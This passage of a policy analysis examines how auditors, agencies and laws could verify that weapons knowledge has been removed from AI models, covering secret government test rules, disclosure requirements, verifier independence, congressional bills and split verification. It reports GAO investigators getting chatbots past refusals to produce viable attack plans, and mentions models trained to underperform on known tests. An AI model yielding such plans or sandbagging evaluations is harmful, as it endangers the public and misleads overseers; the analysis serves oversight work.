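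The government claims three exemptions from the Act for the framework. They cover national security, information protected by a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential advice within government. In the letter, it states that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also claims commercial confidentiality for the messages, because the lists of partners come from companies' customer lists. It says no part of any record can be released separately. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6.

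There is a good security argument for keeping the test itself secret. A developer that knew the hacking tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities the NSA considers decisive. It is harder to see why the seven pages of rules can't be published with a few sensitive lines redacted, especially when several companies have read them. Perhaps everyone who read them had a security clearance, or perhaps the rules contain more information about the threshold than outsiders suppose.

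Critics from different political camps object to the secrecy. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations on the left and right signed a letter asking for the framework's release. The libertarian Cato Institute published *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026).

Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. The order itself disclaims any power to license models, so Allen's claim is about how the arrangement works in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor much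 the same, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

Secrecy may also deter companies that haven't been briefed from volunteering for the review, and it may favor the companies that were invited. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warn that Washington could be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

A removal audit could avoid most of this by keeping the questions secret and publishing the rules. Attackers gain almost nothing from knowing who runs the test, how many times a developer may try, who sees the result and what happens after a failure. The pass mark is also fairly safe to publish, because the natural choice is the score of a model that never learned the subject, and developers are supposed to aim for that. Publishing the threshold is riskier in a test for unusual hacking ability, where a developer might aim just below it.

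### An auditor that published failures

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, took almost the opposite approach. In November 2026 it announced that four of the most widely used chatbots had failed its tests, and named them as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

GAO's investigators had posed as ordinary users that spring, without telling the developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that two of the chatbots gave feasible information for an attack with a homemade explosive and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. All four chatbots refused, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

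None of the tests covered chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or knowledge that had been removed from a model. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new and that the chatbots helped by assembling it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Removing every secret from a model would therefore not have prevented these results.

GAO withheld its prompts, the detailed instructions and the name of the chatbot behind each result, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Its report refers to the chatbots only as Platforms A to D, but it gives the general type of attack, whether the chatbot had suggested a place and time, and how long the work took. The companies could get the findings on request, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

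Identifying the chatbots by letter instead of name doesn't hide much. Because all four failed, an attacker knows that any of them will do, and has an even chance of picking one of the two that helped with explosives. Even if one chatbot had passed, someone choosing at random would have picked a failure three times out of four. Anonymous labels work better when there are dozens of models and few of them fail.

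The labels prevent honest readers from telling which company needs to improve most. But the data could hardly support a ranking anyway, because GAO ran one test per chatbot and gave different chatbots different tasks. Anthropic disputed the comparison. A single success shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Representatives of one company told GAO that, by the company's count, the responses to more than 300 of the agency's prompts were one-third harmless answers, one-third refusals and the rest redirections to something safer.

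GAO could be this open partly because the companies can change their chatbots. About seven months passed between the tests in April and the report's release, and all four companies told GAO that they had improved their products in the meantime. Security researchers who find a software flaw often take a similar approach, telling the maker first and publishing later. But the developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. An auditor who finds residual knowledge in such a model can warn the developer about its next one, but waiting seven months won't make it less risky to publish the current model's name.

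### What developers disclose and what they may black out

Developers' system cards mostly give only total scores and a description of methods. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model beats human experts on a virology test, but not which questions it got right. The 2026 technical report on Beam likewise gives one overall refusal rate for risky biology prompts.

Anthropic publishes much less about nuclear testing because it doesn't release NNSA's results. OpenAI set a useful example in its earlier system cards by admitting that it couldn't assess steps that involve classified information. Such an admission doesn't compromise security, and it stops readers from taking a good score on unclassified physics as proof that the model lacks weapon secrets.

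To support a claim of removal, a card would also need results for a comparison model and for retraining attempts.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which includes a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe the nature of and reason for each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

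That labeling requirement matters for removal audits because a forget set can be both hazardous and commercially valuable. If a redaction is unexplained, readers can't tell whether the developer is protecting the public or its own interests. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that advertises a successful removal despite knowing it failed an audit could be breaking the law. The developer might reply that the law doesn't count risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, as a good deal of biological information is.

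The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, calls for more disclosure to regulators than to the public. Companies that sign it send the EU AI Office a full report on each of their riskiest models, redacting only what national security law requires. The report has to include at least five randomly chosen examples of questions and answers from each relevant evaluation. The public gets a summary at most, and companies can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the code doesn't require companies to explain what they cut.

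Including five random examples from a test in the report would let an official judge whether the test was serious, which few public documents do. It would also give hazardous questions and answers to an office that has no known classified partner. The decision would be easy for an American developer's model that had been through a classified nuclear test, because US secrecy law would keep examples from that test out of the report.

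Both sets of rules are aimed at very large models. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 2.3 × 10^22, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, which is roughly 1/4,400 of the threshold. SB 53 therefore doesn't require the developers with the best-documented removal claims to publish anything about those claims.

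Redactions, like silence, can reveal a result. If a developer publishes its nuclear results when they are good and redacts them when they are bad, readers will soon learn that a redaction means a bad result. The developer should decide before the test which lines of the report to withhold, and withhold the same lines every time, even when the model passes.

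## Who can credibly say that the knowledge is gone

When readers can't see the questions or the answers, a published audit result is worth only as much as their trust in whoever ran the test. A believable verifier needs four things:

- knowledge of the weapons field, so that the questions cover what a weapon-maker would need
- skill at drawing knowledge out of models, including by retraining them
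- independence from anyone who gains by the answer
- the ability to show evidence to the people who must rely on the verdict

Residual knowledge appears in the report only if the questions cover it and the tester draws it out and reports it honestly. If each of these three conditions has an independent 90% chance of being met, the audit has a 73% chance of reporting knowledge that is there. A reader who started at even odds should then take a clean result to mean a 21% chance that the knowledge remains. If any one of the three chances is 50% instead, that figure is 37%. So if readers think a skilled weapons laboratory has a 50% chance of hiding a bad result, its clean result should convince them no more than one from an honest outsider whose questions cover half the subject.

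Showing evidence doesn't raise any of these chances, but it gives readers a reason to believe them.

The table scores six kinds of verifier from 0 to 3 for an audit of an American model. The scores are rough judgments, and adding them up would be misleading because a 0 in one column can ruin an audit.

| Verifier | Weapons knowledge | Skill with models | Independence | Evidence it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
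| The developer | 1: can hire biologists, but has no weapon secrets | 3: has the weights, the training data and the earlier versions | 0: sells or promotes the model | 2: could publish a lot, but picks what to publish |
| Civilian institute (CAISSI) | 1: relies on classified partners | 2: has tested many models on a small budget | 1: sells nothing, but has drawn closer to the White House | 1: has stopped publishing its reports |
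| Weapons agency (NNSA) | 3 for nuclear weapons, much less for biology | 2: spent a year questioning Claude | 2: guards the secrets, but its department uses AI companies' products | 0: must keep questions and answers secret |
| Federally funded research center | 3 for nuclear weapons at the weapons laboratories, varies elsewhere | 2: has technical staff and secure computers | 2: takes no money from developers, but depends on its government sponsor | 1: can show its work to other cleared reviewers |
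| Private auditor (AVERI or SecureBio) | 2 for biology at SecureBio, 0 for nuclear secrets | 2: experienced, but often lacks the weights | 2: separate from developers, but often needs their cooperation | 3: can publish methods and let selected experts check the rest |
| Foreign institute (UK AISI) | 2: has cleared staff and possible defense partners | 3: its researchers have tried to reverse filtering | 2: outside American politics, but works closely with CAISSI | 2: publishes research, but not its partners' secrets |

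Nobody scores well in every column. For nuclear weapons, that is mostly because secrecy rules put the tightest limits on what the most knowledgeable people can show.

### Developers and the auditors they choose

Developers are in the best position to run a removal audit because they know what they filtered, can keep a copy of the model from before unlearning, and have the resources to retrain many times. But their results are also the hardest to believe, because they can test many versions and report only the best one. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading developer tested 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking site and published the top scorer. In a removal audit, that many attempts would make a lucky pass much more likely.

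Private auditors don't sell the model, but they may need the developer's goodwill to get access to it. According to Trask and colleagues, evaluators tend to get copies of a developer's weights only if they have a deep relationship with the developer, and some of them are its employees. An auditor can therefore become less independent as it gains skill and access. Of the 30 people who wrote up AVERI's double-blind trial, half list Google, whose model was tested, as an affiliation, and only four list AVERI. That is reasonable for a paper about a new method, but it would make an audit report look less independent.

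SecureBio has a similar problem. OpenAI has used its evaluations, and SecureBio helped Anthropic build automated virology tests. There is no sign that this work has influenced SecureBio's findings, and an organization that refused to work with developers would probably know less about their models. But SecureBio should disclose who paid for an audit and whether it helped the developer prepare for the test.

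Developers will soon need more of these auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force", which President Trump set up to deal with what he calls super intelligence, gave developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A developer that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one, so it would be better if a third party picked the auditor and developers paid for audits through a common fund.

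An auditor can test an open-weight model after release without the developer's cooperation, but it won't have the forget set or a comparison model unless the developer supplies them.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI doesn't sell AI, and the Associated Press describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the department dropped its choice of director, a former Anthropic researcher named Burns, within days of hiring him. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the department instead picked Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST, the center's parent institute, was also serving as the center's acting director, according to the Associated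 Press report carried by ABC News.

The White House has also become more involved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. The planned move goes further than the informal reporting to the White House that the Associated Press described.

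Critics fear political interference in decisions on subjects such as bioweapons, while others hope that the center will gain prominence and money. It needs the money, since its budget is only $10 million a year. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft House bill that would authorize $100 million a year. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The request is helpful, but it looks less impartial because the center tests OpenAI's models.

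More money would buy better questions and more retraining attempts, but prominence would not reassure a reader who doubts that the center would publish a bad result. Readers could also distrust a failing grade. The administration has been in a public dispute with Anthropic, so failing Claude could look like punishment, and passing a model from a company on better terms with the administration could look like a reward, even if both grades were right. A director hired directly from Anthropic would have raised the suspicion that the center favored Claude.

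The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. A driver who distrusts the government can look at the measurements. A removal auditor can't share its most important data, so its independence has to be more obvious than a crash tester's. CAISSI could help by giving its director a fixed term and publishing a rule on who may see a verdict before it is final.

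### When the tester is also a customer

The Energy Department both tests and uses AI models. Anthropic says its multi-year partnership with the department could affect all 17 national laboratories. It lists their past projects, including the nuclear classifier it built with NNSA and the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore. Livermore designs nuclear weapons, so experts who judge a model there could have colleagues who rely on it.

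A customer might go easy on a supplier it likes, and in a removal audit the department also has a reason to prefer that a model keep its nuclear knowledge. Anthropic offers Claude partly to help scientists research frontier nuclear technology, and a model that had lost a lot of nuclear physics would be worse at that. The department might therefore favor a narrow filter, which is more likely to leave something dangerous behind.

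However, NNSA exists partly to keep weapon secrets from spreading, and would be deeply embarrassed if a model it had cleared turned out to contain them. Its testers probably care more about that than about the convenience of a research tool. The relationship can also turn hostile, as it did with Anthropic in early 2026.

In October 2025, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a proposal to give the department a compulsory testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that refused to take part. The program would arrange outside assessments and, where feasible, blind evaluations. Graders who don't know whose model they are grading can't easily favor a supplier, although a model's style may reveal its developer. The department could also, at almost no cost, keep test results from its purchasing staff until the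 verdict is final.

### Research centers as outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists criticized a different conflict of interest in the government's classified test of hacking ability, where the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. This slightly overstates the director's role, because the NSA shares responsibility for setting up the test with two other agencies, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. But the Federation's main complaint holds, since no outside expert checks the standard or the decisions.

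The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers and bases its proposal on FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services. Under FedRAMP, independent assessors examine a service before an agency authorizes it. The centers have no stake in whether a developer's model passes because their agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work.

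That makes them independent of developers but not of the government. NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors. NSA also sponsors one of the Federation's suggested centers, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A nuclear version would have the same problem, because the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, all work for NNSA. Still, Los Alamos and Livermore have reviewed each other's weapon designs for decades and have long been rivals, so one might be willing to find fault with the other's audit.

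The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable, since the centers already have defense contracts, technical staff and secure facilities. For a removal audit, grading time gives a rough idea of the extra work. The audit in the earlier example, with 200 open-ended questions, needed 267 hours of grading. Regrading everything would take a second laboratory another 267 hours, or most of a month for two people. Regrading a random fifth would take 53 hours, or about seven working days for one person.

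The experts' time is a bigger constraint than their salaries, which are trivial next to the cost of training a model. A cleared weapons scientist who regrades one audit isn't available for the next, so checking a random sample seems much more realistic than repeating the whole test.

### The three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI, each with a different role for outside testers. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

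| Bill | Who examines the models | How the government could stop a release | Main doubt for a removal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary could block it | The evaluators would answer to a political appointee |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | It could refuse to approve the model | The organizations may lack access to weapon secrets |
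| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order | The organizations would judge overall risk, not whether knowledge is gone |

The SAFE AI Act would give testers the best access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch the filter run, save a copy of the model before unlearning and see how many versions the developer tried. An auditor who arrives after the work is finished has to take the developer's word for much of this. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes". But evaluators who stay at one company for years may grow friendly with its staff, so they should probably rotate between companies. Because the evaluators would work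 for the government, any doubts about the Commerce Department's independence would also apply to every test. Most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the current voluntary system, which the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls voluntary "in name only". A licensing system gives an audit force, but it also makes a false pass more valuable to the developer.

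The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Under the July version, which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised, licensed verification organizations would decide whether a developer's safety framework reduces catastrophic risk enough, and an auditor would separately certify that the developer follows it. Policy Gradients, a publication that supports the bill, argues that this approach uses the AI industry's specialists and leaves the Commerce Department to license the verification organizations and step in when danger is imminent.

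In the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the verification organizations could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. They could also hire specialists, perhaps including a weapons laboratory, for part of an assessment, but would remain fully responsible for it. If a laboratory did the nuclear part, an organization without security clearances would be responsible for a conclusion it couldn't read.

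The July version's standard is also poorly suited to judging removal. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verification organization could approve a very useful model that still had some weapons knowledge. The definition of that risk excludes publicly accessible information, which is what most filters try to remove. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending must hire a verification organization, so the requirement doesn't cover EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind the best-known filtered language models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July version lets officials raise the Act's thresholds but not lower them, and predicts that the new office would be underpowered.

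The July version does include a good safeguard, an annual GAO report to Congress on how independent the verification organizations are from the AI industry. The report would come too late to fix a particular audit, but it would make it harder for lenient organizations to go unnoticed for long.

### A verdict that another country has to believe

An audit that satisfies Americans may do little to convince other countries. Suppose the United States tells Brazil that an American open-weight model contains no nuclear weapon secrets. Brazil would have very little reason to believe this. It can download the model and run its own biology tests, but it has no nuclear weapons program to supply secret questions. The United States can't share its questions either, because American law limits such sharing and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries with nuclear weapons from helping others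 to make them.

If a developer in a rival state such as China announces that it has removed weapons knowledge from an open-weight model, American laboratories can download the weights and test the model without that state's permission. But they won't have the developer's forget set or an unfiltered version of the model for comparison, so they could establish that they found no dangerous knowledge but not that the developer had removed any.

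If the Americans find weapons knowledge, other countries may suspect that they are trying to damage a competitor. That suspicion makes an announced failure less convincing but does not weaken an announced pass. Suppose the test catches surviving knowledge 90% of the time, and a third country thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States would announce a failure whatever it found. If that country starts from even odds that the knowledge is there, an announced failure raises its estimate to 76%, compared with nearly 100% if it fully trusted the tester. An announced pass lowers its estimate to 9%, the same as for a trusted tester.

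The calculation above works only for a tester whose sole temptation is to exaggerate failure, so it doesn't support asking rivals to test each other's models, though it may seem to. A rival may also have reason to hide failure, so its silence doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If Chinese weapons scientists found American design secrets in an American model, they would have gained useful intelligence and would have little reason to tell anyone. They could even falsely announce that the model had passed, since that might keep it available for them to study.

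A closed model is harder still to audit, because the rival has to get its questions to the model without revealing them. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a secure enclave would protect the questions only if the cloud company and the chipmaker don't collude. A British or Singaporean institute might accept that risk for moderately sensitive questions. Chinese officials would almost certainly refuse, because they would have to trust an American cloud company and an American chip designer with their nuclear secrets, and the US government could pressure both companies.

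For biology and much of chemistry, countries could appoint a joint panel of experts. Each member could write some of the questions, and all of them could grade the same answers under a confidentiality agreement. A verdict shared by experts from countries that distrust each other would be more persuasive than any single institute's. The questions would still have to leave out the most dangerous material, because every member would see them.

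### Splitting the work between cleared and uncleared people

Nuclear secrets need another approach. In split verification, cleared testers judge the content and uncleared auditors check the procedure. The auditors never read the test questions or answers, so they could come from several countries.

They could hash the model's weights to confirm that the laboratory tested the same file that the public can download. They could also require the laboratory to hand over a hash of its questions and pass mark before the model arrives, if a classification official agrees to release the hash. They could count the versions the developer submitted and insist on a verdict for each.

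An auditor who can't read the models' answers could still test whether the cleared experts recognize weapons knowledge. Suppose a government laboratory prepares ten control models, five with weapons knowledge and five without, and adds the audited model under a random label. The experts question all 11 and record a yes or no for each. When the verdicts are final, the laboratory reveals which models were the controls. Experts who were guessing would get all ten controls right only about once in 1,024 attempts, so a perfect score would give the auditor good evidence that the experts can recognize the knowledge when it is there.

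An expert who wanted to help the developer could cheat by flagging the obvious controls and passing everything else. Some of the controls should therefore retain only a little of the knowledge, perhaps about a single topic. One laboratory should also build the controls and another should question them.

A cleared employee could still tell the experts which model is which. Control models that contain weapon secrets have to stay with cleared people, so the auditors can't attach the random labels themselves. An attested program could attach them and keep the key secret until the experts had given their verdicts, but both sides would then have to trust the machine running it.

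Arms-control researchers have faced this problem before. In 2007 Britain and Norway began working on how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. They developed a radiation detector with an information barrier, which hid the measurements and showed only whether the object had passed. The warhead's owner has to be sure that the detector reveals nothing else, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has rigged it. A labeling machine for removal audits would have to provide the same two assurances, though its task would be simpler because it only has to shuffle files.

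Split verification also can't show that the experts asked about the right things. If both laboratories share a mistaken idea of what a terrorist would need, they may build controls around that idea, sort all ten correctly and still miss a model that contains other weapons knowledge. Only another person with weapons knowledge could notice the mistake. Within the United States, GAO could help, since it answers to Congress rather than the President and already audits NNSA's weapons programs. Cleared GAO staff, or experts working for them, could read a sample of the questions and answers and tell Congress whether the test was serious.

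The split would give an audience such as Brazil several facts that its own auditors had checked, instead of a bare assurance. Brazil would still have to trust American experts on the content, but those experts would have much less room to cheat. China would have less reason to accept the result, because the same government would employ the testers, build the controls and write the questions. If the model is open-weight, Chinese officials would probably prefer to download it and ask their own questions.
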